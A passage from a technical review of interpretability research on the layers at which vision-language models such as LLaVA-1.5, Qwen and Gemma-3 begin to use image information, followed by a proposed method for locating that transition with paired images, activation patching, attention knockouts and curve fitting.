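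The larger Gemma-3 models also had higher total visual integration, after adjustment for the size of their hidden states. Long and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at resisting misleading language priors. But the score rose even for questions that the model answered the same way without the image. The larger models' hidden states may change more when an image is present, whether or not the question needs the image.

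### Checkpoints during training

Long and colleagues also examined copies of LLaVA-1.5 saved during instruction tuning, the stage in which the model learns to answer questions about images. The integration point stayed near layer 12 throughout, while average total visual integration on ViLP rose. They conclude that earlier training largely determines the layer at which the model begins to use the image, and that instruction tuning increases how much the model uses it.

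However, they used layer 9 to calculate total visual integration for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two estimates are three layers apart, so a real shift of two or three layers during tuning would be hard to detect.

They also say that the point appears to reflect the architecture, but the checkpoints can't show this because they share both a design and a language model that had already learned from a vast amount of text. That earlier training could have set the layer. The layer could also have been set by the need to settle on an answer, which a language model has to do even without an image. A better test would compare two models with the same design and different text training. Yu and Lee found similar stages in LLaVA models built on two different language models, which suggests that the choice of language model matters little, but they compared only one pair.

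Palacios and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that something does move. They gave each model two versions of every question, one with the image and one with a caption in its place. For each question, they found the one with the most similar hidden state among the image versions, then checked how high that neighbour ranked among the caption versions:

Δ = (2 / N²) × Σᵢ rᵢ

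Here N is the number of questions and rᵢ is the neighbour's rank. If images and captions produce the same pattern of similarities, Δ is close to 0. If the two patterns are unrelated, the average rank is N/2 and Δ is 1.

The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B from comparing the average hidden state of some image tokens with that of the caption's tokens. Δ is averaged over both directions.

| Layers | Δ before tuning | Δ after tuning |
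|---|---|---|
| Early (1–5) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Middle (6–17) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Late (18–32) | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Image and caption already matched well in the late layers before tuning. Tuning improved the match mainly in the middle layers, so the image tokens came to resemble text in earlier layers. Training can therefore change the depth at which image content becomes text-like. The integration point could still be stable, because Long and colleagues measure only the last token.

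### Training only some of the layers

In another experiment, Palacios and colleagues tuned only layers 6–16 of the 32 language-model layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across 20 benchmarks, this model reached 98.9% of the performance of a fully tuned one. When they tuned the other 21 layers instead, it reached 93.7%.

The difference was smaller for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Tuning layers 8–25, half of its layers, gave 100.4% of full performance, and tuning the other half gave 98.0%. So this model could do nearly as well without any change to its middle layers during this stage.

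One likely reason is that OneVision's middle layers had already adapted to images. Its developers train the whole model on 85 million image–text pairs before instruction tuning, whereas LLaVA-1.5's first stage trains only the connector. Palacios and colleagues also trained OneVision's image encoder in both conditions, so the encoder could adapt to the fixed layers. Testing both models before tuning would show how much they still had to learn.

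Tuning the outer layers seems to have damaged LLaVA's general abilities, which would explain part of its larger loss on image tasks. On six text-only benchmarks, the model with tuned outer layers reached only 91.7% of the fully tuned model's performance, compared with 99.4% for the one with tuned middle layers. The outer-layer model's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 60.5% to 41.9%. OneVision's text scores did not suffer.

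However, the advantage of tuning the middle layers was greater on benchmarks where the image mattered more. Palacios and colleagues measured this with

image reliance = (score with image − score without image) / score with image

The rank correlation between image reliance and the advantage was about 0.5 in both models. General damage alone would not obviously produce this pattern, so the middle layers probably have a special role in learning to use images.

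They also tuned eight consecutive layers at a time and got the best results in the early-to-middle part of the stack, which confirms that the position of the tuned layers matters and not just their number. But even these narrower windows are too wide to show whether one layer is decisive or several are. They also show where training helps most, which may not be where the image first affects the answer.

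### Designs that control where the image enters

In a LLaVA-style model, text tokens can attend to the image at every layer, so the design doesn't determine where the model uses it. Other designs allow this only at certain layers. In Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, text tokens can take in image information only at the cross-attention layers, one of which follows every four ordinary layers. An abrupt change at one layer of such a model may only reflect where the developers put a cross-attention layer.

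When Palacios and colleagues switched off some of this model's cross-attention layers, it reached 103.5% of its normal performance with only those between layers 10 and 65 active, but 39.5% with only those outside that range active. The developers had trained the encoder and the cross-attention layers but never adjusted the language model for images. The middle layers of a text model therefore seem well suited to receiving image information even when the model has not been adjusted for it.

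Another design, DeepStack, adds image features to the language model at several depths. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how its versions differ. In the original version, the input contains a coarse view of the whole image in 576 tokens, and later layers receive close-up crops, with four times as many tokens for a square image. In Qwen3-VL, the later features cover the same patches as the input but come from different depths of the image encoder.

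The extra features help most with fine detail. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), adding DeepStack to a test model raised its average benchmark score from 74.7 to 76.0. Scores rose from 71.9 to 74.2 on infographic questions and from 89.5 to 91.1 on document questions.

DeepStack also complicates activation patching. Suppose a researcher replaces the image tokens for a green banana with those for a yellow one at the first layer. If later layers then add features from the green banana, the model receives a mixture of both pictures. The researcher has to replace those features too, or the test may understate the role of the image tokens.

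Bulat, Baldrati and colleagues (2026) instead reduced the number of layers with access to the image. In *VISion On Request*, they first removed all image tokens from random sets of layers in LLaVA-OneVision. Performance held up on tasks such as checking whether an object is present, but fell sharply on documents and charts.

They then built a model in which many layers process only text. Some evenly spaced layers let the text tokens read the image, and others also update the image tokens. A small network selects which of these updating layers to run for each question. They found that a third of the layers of each kind was enough to match the original model, and that fewer were often enough. Since evenly spaced layers work well, a model can apparently learn to use the image at whichever layers its designers choose.

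### Three designs with the same training

Most comparisons between designs use models trained on different data. Suharitdamrong and colleagues (June 2026) avoided this by training three designs on the same data, with the same image encoder and language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

- **In the sequence.** The image tokens stand alongside the text tokens, as in LLaVA.
- **Gated cross-attention.** Separate layers feed image features to the text tokens.
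- **Attention only.** The language model's own attention steps can read image features, but those features are not part of the sequence.

The first design gave the best results overall. Attention-only models came close, and gated cross-attention was well behind. The gaps were largest for video and for reading text in images. All three designs made the same number of passes through the data, but the first uses much more computation per pass, so the gaps might narrow with equal computation.

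In the gated design, each layer l updates the text tokens' hidden states h by

h ← h + tanh(α_l) × c

where c is the output of cross-attention and α_l is a number that starts at 0 and changes during training. A second gate of the same kind controls a feed-forward step. After training, the gates are the same for every question. How much each layer admits from the image is therefore partly a property of the model, but one that it learned.

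When a design puts the image tokens in the sequence, they can attend to one another and change gradually from layer to layer. This can help the model combine letters spread over several patches. In the other two designs, each layer receives its own version of the encoder's output, and the patches never exchange information inside the language model.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested where fine detail matters by removing the finest spatial variation from the image features in one quarter of the layers at a time. Performance fell most in models with image tokens in the sequence, mainly on text and charts and when the blurring was in the two middle quarters. Gated models were almost unaffected.

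The study did not calculate visual integration points, but its models would be ideal for this. They use the same language models and training data, so a difference in the layer would have to come from the models' design.

### When one token carries the image

In some models, which token carries the image information matters more than which layer. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, which they call native multimodal models. These models were trained from scratch on images and text and can generate both. Most of the image information that reaches the text passes through a special end-of-image token that follows each picture.

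Serra and colleagues showed the models photos of 100 kinds of animals and used the same overlap score as Palacios and colleagues to measure how well each token's hidden states grouped by animal. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token's score rose above 0.4 after the first few layers and stayed high. The ordinary image tokens gradually lost this information after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, ordinary image tokens scored above 0.4 and the end-of-image token scored below 0.1 in later layers.

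In the native models, blocking the text from attending to the end-of-image token hurt performance more than blocking it from all the image tokens. Replacing the token's hidden state could also change the model's answer about what was in the picture. In Chameleon, the last image token received much more attention than the end-of-image token in the later layers, but its hidden states contained almost no information about the animal.

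The ability to generate images does not explain the gate. Serra and colleagues tested two other image-generating models, Janus and VILA-U, which were built from pretrained language models, and neither had one. Training from scratch may be the cause, but so may the image encoders in Chameleon and Emu3, which were not trained to match text. Further training can remove the gate without changing the model's basic design. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the native models so that information passed through many image tokens instead.

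A gate also splits the transfer into two steps, from the image to the end-of-image token and then from that token to the text. Long and colleagues' measure would not detect the first step.

### Captions and written reasoning

Long and colleagues used questions that a model can answer with one word or letter. Longer answers are harder to study with attention knockout, because small changes compound across tokens. If blocking the image lowers the probability of each token by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.8%.

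Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, solve this by taking a root that depends on the answer's length:

change = 100% × (q^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L)

Here p is the probability of the whole answer without the block, q is its probability with the block, and L is the number of tokens. In the example, the change is now −5%.

They applied this to three models, using questions about text in photos, captions, and questions about charts that the models answered step by step. Each knockout covered nine layers. The text tokens took in the image at different points in different models. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, this happened in two stages, starting in the earliest layers. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it happened in one stage, starting at the first cross-attention layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it also happened in one stage, but only in the middle layers. Long and colleagues' integration points put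 the three model families in the same order, which is good evidence that the timing differs between models.

A layer measured on one-word answers doesn't describe the whole process of writing a caption. After information from the image had passed into the text tokens, Llama, Qwen and LLaVA all also used the image directly when choosing each new token. This direct use continued to the last layers in Llama and Qwen but faded in LLaVA.

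Dependence on the image also varied from word to word. In Qwen's captions, blocking the text's access to the image lowered the probability for "another" by 55% but for "of" by only 5%. An average over a whole caption can therefore hide how strongly a few words depend on the image.

"Examine" and "look" were among the most affected words in the chart answers. Saporita and colleagues treat them as strongly grounded in the image, but these words don't describe anything in the chart. Without access to the chart, the model may just be less likely to start a sentence about examining it.

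The image mattered much less for the final answer to a chart question. When Saporita and colleagues supplied the written reasoning and measured only the answer, blocking the text's access to the image had little effect in Llama and Qwen, because the reasoning already contained the necessary facts. If someone compares runs with and without the image but includes the same reasoning in both, the hidden states before the answer may be nearly identical. This could wrongly suggest that the model ignored the image, even though the reasoning depended on it.

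### Adding sound

Audio-visual models take in sound as well as pictures, and they may begin to use each at a different layer. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They used 500 videos, half of them with the soundtrack swapped for one from another video. When asked to describe the sounds, the model often described what the visible objects would sound like. A language model graded the descriptions at 60% for ordinary videos and 23% for those with swapped soundtracks.

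The sounds could still be read from the audio tokens' hidden states with the logit lens, which scored 61.4% on the swapped soundtracks. The researchers then blocked the words of the description from attending to the sound or the video, nine layers at a time. For both inputs, the damage began in the middle layers and was greatest in the last ones, so sound and video seem to reach the answer at similar depths. Blocking the video in the last layers greatly improved descriptions of the sound, so the video had been overriding the sound there.

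The importance of the last layers seems to conflict with *From Senses to Decisions*, which found that the same model could answer questions about videos just as well after losing all video and sound tokens at layer 26 of 36. The type of answer probably explains the difference. Those questions were multiple choice, while a description needs new details for one word after another, much like Saporita and colleagues' captions. The layers that matter can therefore depend on what the user asks the same model to write.

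Training may explain why Qwen2.5-Omni relies more on the video than on the sound. Selvakumar and colleagues gave the related model Qwen2.5-VL the same videos without sound, along with the start of each description. For 66% of the tokens that described sounds, its top prediction matched the token Qwen2.5-Omni had produced. This suggests that Qwen2.5-Omni kept much of the behaviour of a model trained only on images and text. But the start of the description also makes some words easy to guess, so the figure overstates how much comes from the video.

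### Which models researchers can study

Long and colleagues' calculation requires a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can't run it on models available only through a company's interface. The newest models Long and colleagues tested were from 2025, including Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Other groups have since used knockouts or patching on newer open models, such as Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Gemma 4.

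Experiments on training need even more access. Palacios and colleagues could tune selected layers in only two models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, whose developers had published their training code and data. Both models started from pretrained text models, so these experiments can't show whether the middle layers would be as important in a model trained on images and text together from the start.

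## How can the transition be located in a new model?

Researchers have applied most of these methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it is a good model for comparing them. The table includes a logit-lens result from *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which measured the layer at which the correct word's score rises above the scores of competing words. That study does not give the model's size, but its layer numbers run to 31, which fits the 7B version.

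| Method | Layers | Event it detects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between runs with and without the image | 9, or about 12 in training checkpoints | Onset: the image starts to matter more for questions that need it | Long and colleagues |
| Probes for dog breed | 5–11, 12–15, 16–32 | Readout: the last token reflects the wording, then the answer, then its format | Yu and Lee |
| Class neighbourhoods | 12 | Peak: hidden states group most clearly by what the picture shows | Palacios and colleagues |
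| Probe for the right answer | About 14 | Completion: the probe nearly matches the full model | Palacios and colleagues |
| Logit lens | From about 21, highest at 24 | Readout: the output layer favours the correct word | *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* |
| Removing the image from five layers | Near 8 | Peak: the loss does the most damage | Palacios and colleagues |
| Removing the image from the bottom layers up | About 16 | Latest useful onset: from here on, the image comes too late to help | Palacios and colleagues |
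| Zeroing the image tokens | 18–20 | Completion: the text tokens have what they need | Song and colleagues |
| Swapping image tokens between photos | About 20 | Handover complete: the subject's identity has passed to later tokens | Cohen and colleagues |

Most of the spread in reported layers comes from measuring different events. In a single run, the text tokens could receive much of the image information around layer 8, contain a readable answer by layer 14 and favour the right word from layer 21. A difference of one layer between papers may reflect only numbering, because some groups count from 0 and others from 1. Palacios and colleagues count from 0, so their layer 8 is the ninth layer, which Long and colleagues also chose.

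Some disagreements are harder to explain. The two estimates from Long and colleagues are three layers apart. The late drop that Song and colleagues found around layer 29 does not appear in the removal tests by Palacios and colleagues. It may be a side effect of setting image tokens to zero.

Results conflict on when the image stops being useful. If an image introduced at layer 16 or later comes too late to help, swapping the image tokens at layer 17 should not change the answer, yet Cohen and colleagues found that such swaps affected the answer until around layer 20. Running both tests on the same questions would show whether the type of question explains the difference.

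In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the integration point that Long and colleagues chose and the rise in early-output accuracy that Song and colleagues found both occur near layer 18. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gap between the runs opens about ten layers before the output layer favours the right word. The two methods therefore detect different events, which happen to occur close together in Qwen.

### Choosing the images and questions

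A researcher studying a new model can avoid much of this confusion by running every method on the same questions. The best inputs are pairs of images that call for different answers to the same question, such as a green and a yellow banana with "What colour is the banana?" If the images are the same size, both prompts have the same length, which avoids the side effects of a blind run.

Real image pairs are also better than noise for activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with real replacements in GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". When they added noise to the subject, the patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. Across window sizes, the peak was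 two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use.

The model must answer correctly for both images, or there is no answer to transfer. This filter favours easy questions, so the researcher should report how many pairs it removes. On Salazar and colleagues' seven sets of mirrored photos, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%.

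The researcher then asks a second question about the same two images, such as "How many bananas are there?" The answer to this one stays the same. The gap at each layer becomes

G(l) = average distance for the colour question − average distance for the counting question

where each distance compares the last token's hidden states for the two images. This sorts the questions by design instead of by the model's output. If the images come first, the image tokens are identical for both questions, so any gap must arise at later tokens. Other pairs should show different numbers of bananas in the same colour. Counting then becomes the question whose answer changes, so a difference in wording can't produce the gap.

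Some gap near the top layers is still inevitable, because the two photos lead to different answers for only one of the questions. As a text-only control, the researcher can replace the photos with the sentences "There is one green banana" and "There is one yellow banana" and check whether the gap appears at the same layer.

### Confidence intervals for the gap

Asking both questions about the same images also makes the gap more precise. Its standard error is

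standard error = s / √n

where n is the number of image pairs and s is the standard deviation of the difference between a pair's two distances. As an example, suppose the distances for each question have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.75. Then s is 0.014, and 200 pairs give a standard error of 0.001. Two unrelated groups of 200 questions would give 0.002, and the researcher would need four times as many questions to match the paired design.

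A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap. In a 28-layer model with no gap at any layer, one or two of these intervals will exclude zero by chance, so a single early layer whose interval excludes zero does not establish an onset.

The single-layer hypothesis also implies that the early gaps are close to zero. To test this, the researcher should set a margin in advance, such as 5% of the final gap, and check that the early intervals lie entirely within that margin of zero. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough, because the intervals in a small study are wide and can include zero even when the gap is large.

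### Patching each group of tokens

The next step is to patch the image tokens, the question tokens and the last token separately at every layer. The markers between the question and the last token also need to be patched separately, because they can carry image information.

The restoration score should use the logit of "Yellow" minus the logit of "Green" instead of the probability of "Yellow".

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this kind of measure most, but they warn that it can improve just because a patch damages the model and lowers the original answer's score. Recording both scores therefore helps. If "Green" falls and "Yellow" rises, the patched tokens carried the colour. If "Green" falls but "Yellow" does not rise, the patch may only have disrupted the run, or raising "Yellow" may also require information from unpatched tokens.

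Patching one group at a time can miss effects that depend on two groups together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculated how much it can miss in idealised cases. When the connection between the patched places is a weighted sum plus a constant, single patches can't detect terms that multiply quantities from different places. In a cubic formula, these make up three of the ten possible terms (30.0%) for two places and 71.4% for five.

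Patching the token groups together as well as separately helps, because their separate curves can greatly understate how much image information they hold. This happens, for example, if the image tokens and the question tokens each restore 0.1 alone but 0.9 together.

Locating the transition does not require unusual resources. Salazar and colleagues ran each of their main experiments in a few hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

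### Blocking attention in windows

Knockouts then show which layers the model needs, but using wide windows of layers can exaggerate a peak. When Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together in GPT-2 XL, the peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first.

For knockouts, a researcher can likewise block windows of 1, 3, 5 and 9 layers and compare each result with the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak that appears only with nine-layer windows is an effect of the whole window and is weak evidence about its middle layer.

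*VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) offers a rule for finding the layers where reading from the image starts and ends. The study blocked all tokens after the relevant text or image from attending to it, one layer at a time, in Qwen3-VL models. The start and end are the first and last layers where blocking causes at least 10% of the damage caused by blocking every layer. The rule allows for a transfer that spans several layers, but it could miss a very gradual one. If 36 layers contributed equally, each would account for about 3% of the damage, and none would qualify.

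Extending a block gradually from either end of the model avoids this problem. Blocking the text's access to the image from layer 1 upwards shows how late the model can first access the image and still answer correctly. Blocking it from the final layer downwards shows how early the model has enough image information to answer. If all the useful transfer happened at layer 12, the answer would survive a block on layers 1–11 or on layer 13 and above, but not if either block also included layer 12. Both tests would then point to the same layer. If the transfer took several layers, the answers would get worse gradually as each block grew.

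### Testing for a sharp transition

A poor choice of measure can make a gradual transition look sharp. Suppose patching the last token in an eight-layer model raises the score difference evenly, from −8 with no patch to 8 after layer 8, in steps of 2. If "Yellow" and "Green" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Yellow" is 2% after layer 2, then 12%, 50% and 88% after layers 3, 4 and 5. Accuracy changes even more abruptly, because the answer flips at layer 4. Heimersheim and Nanda show a real case in GPT-2 medium, where a modest rise in the score difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability.

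Once the curve is in score differences, the researcher can compare three shapes. A step has one level before a certain layer and another from that layer on. A straight line rises by the same amount at every layer. An S-curve covers the cases in between:

f(l) = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp(−(l − m) / w))

Here a and b are the lower and upper levels, m is the midpoint and w sets the width. The curve takes about 4.4w layers to go from 10% to 90% of its rise. As w approaches 0, it becomes a step.

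In statistics, searching for a step in a series of values is called change-point estimation. A simple method tries every possible break, averages the values on each side and keeps the break with the smallest squared error. This method always returns a layer, even when there is no step. If the values change by the same amount at every layer, for example, it returns the middle layer.

The table gives invented restoration scores for the last token in two eight-layer models. Half of the image pairs are for fitting the shapes and half for testing them.

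| Layer | Model A, fitting half | Model A, test half | Model B, fitting half | Model B, test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best step is at layer 5 in both models, but their errors on the test half distinguish them. Each number below is the square root of the average squared error.

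| Shape | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| S-curve | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Straight line | 0.21 | 0.10 |

For model A, a step function fits the data almost as well as an S-curve, and the S-curve rises in less than one layer, so the transition is as sharp as layer-by-layer data can show. For model B, the S-curve fits far better than the step function and rises over about three layers.

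Testing on held-out questions matters because an S-curve is more flexible than a step and nearly always fits better on the questions used to fit it. It also guards against choosing a layer that stands out by chance.

Describing distance curves may require a fourth shape, which stays flat and then climbs steadily from a certain layer. Neither a step nor a straight line describes such a curve well, because it has a single onset but no jump.

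### A confidence interval for the layer

A researcher can use the bootstrap to find out how much the estimated layer depends on the sample. This means drawing a new sample of image pairs from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and fitting the curve again. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 950 estimates give a 95% interval. The researcher should resample whole image pairs, not layers, because neighbouring layers are not independent.

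The width of the transition needs its own interval, because the midpoint's interval can be narrow even when the transition is gradual. With enough image pairs, the bootstrap might place model B's midpoint between 4.4 and 4.6, even though its transition takes three layers.

An average curve can also be gradual because different questions have sharp transitions at different layers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* gives a reason to expect such variation. The study replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 36-layer model, on questions the model had answered wrongly. Replacing the last 5 layers corrected some answers, but others required replacing the last 20. Fitting a curve to each image pair separately would show whether the individual transitions are sharp.

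### Repeating the test on other tasks

The transition layer may differ from one kind of question to another. The whole procedure should therefore be repeated for at least naming an object, comparing positions, counting and reading text, with and without a list of possible answers.

Rewording the question probably matters less than listing the options. Salazar and colleagues tried four wordings for spatial relations on synthetic images, and between 86.5% and 98.0% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers followed the patched question tokens, depending on the wording.

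### What would refute a single-layer claim

The claim that a model's last token starts to use the image at a single layer would be wrong if, on new questions, the gap were reliably above the margin well before that layer. It would also be wrong if the onset differed between tasks or prompt formats, with confidence intervals for the differences that exclude zero.

The claim that the transition is sharp would fail if the S-curve fit new questions clearly better than the step did and the whole confidence interval for the width of its rise lay above one layer. Both conditions should also hold for individual image pairs, since averaging sharp transitions at different layers could produce the same gradual curve.

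The broadest claim about the transition layer is that no earlier layer uses the image to work out the answer. Patching the question tokens can refute this even if the last token changes abruptly. If swapping the question tokens' hidden states several layers earlier changes the answer from "Green" to "Yellow", the model has already begun to use the image there.
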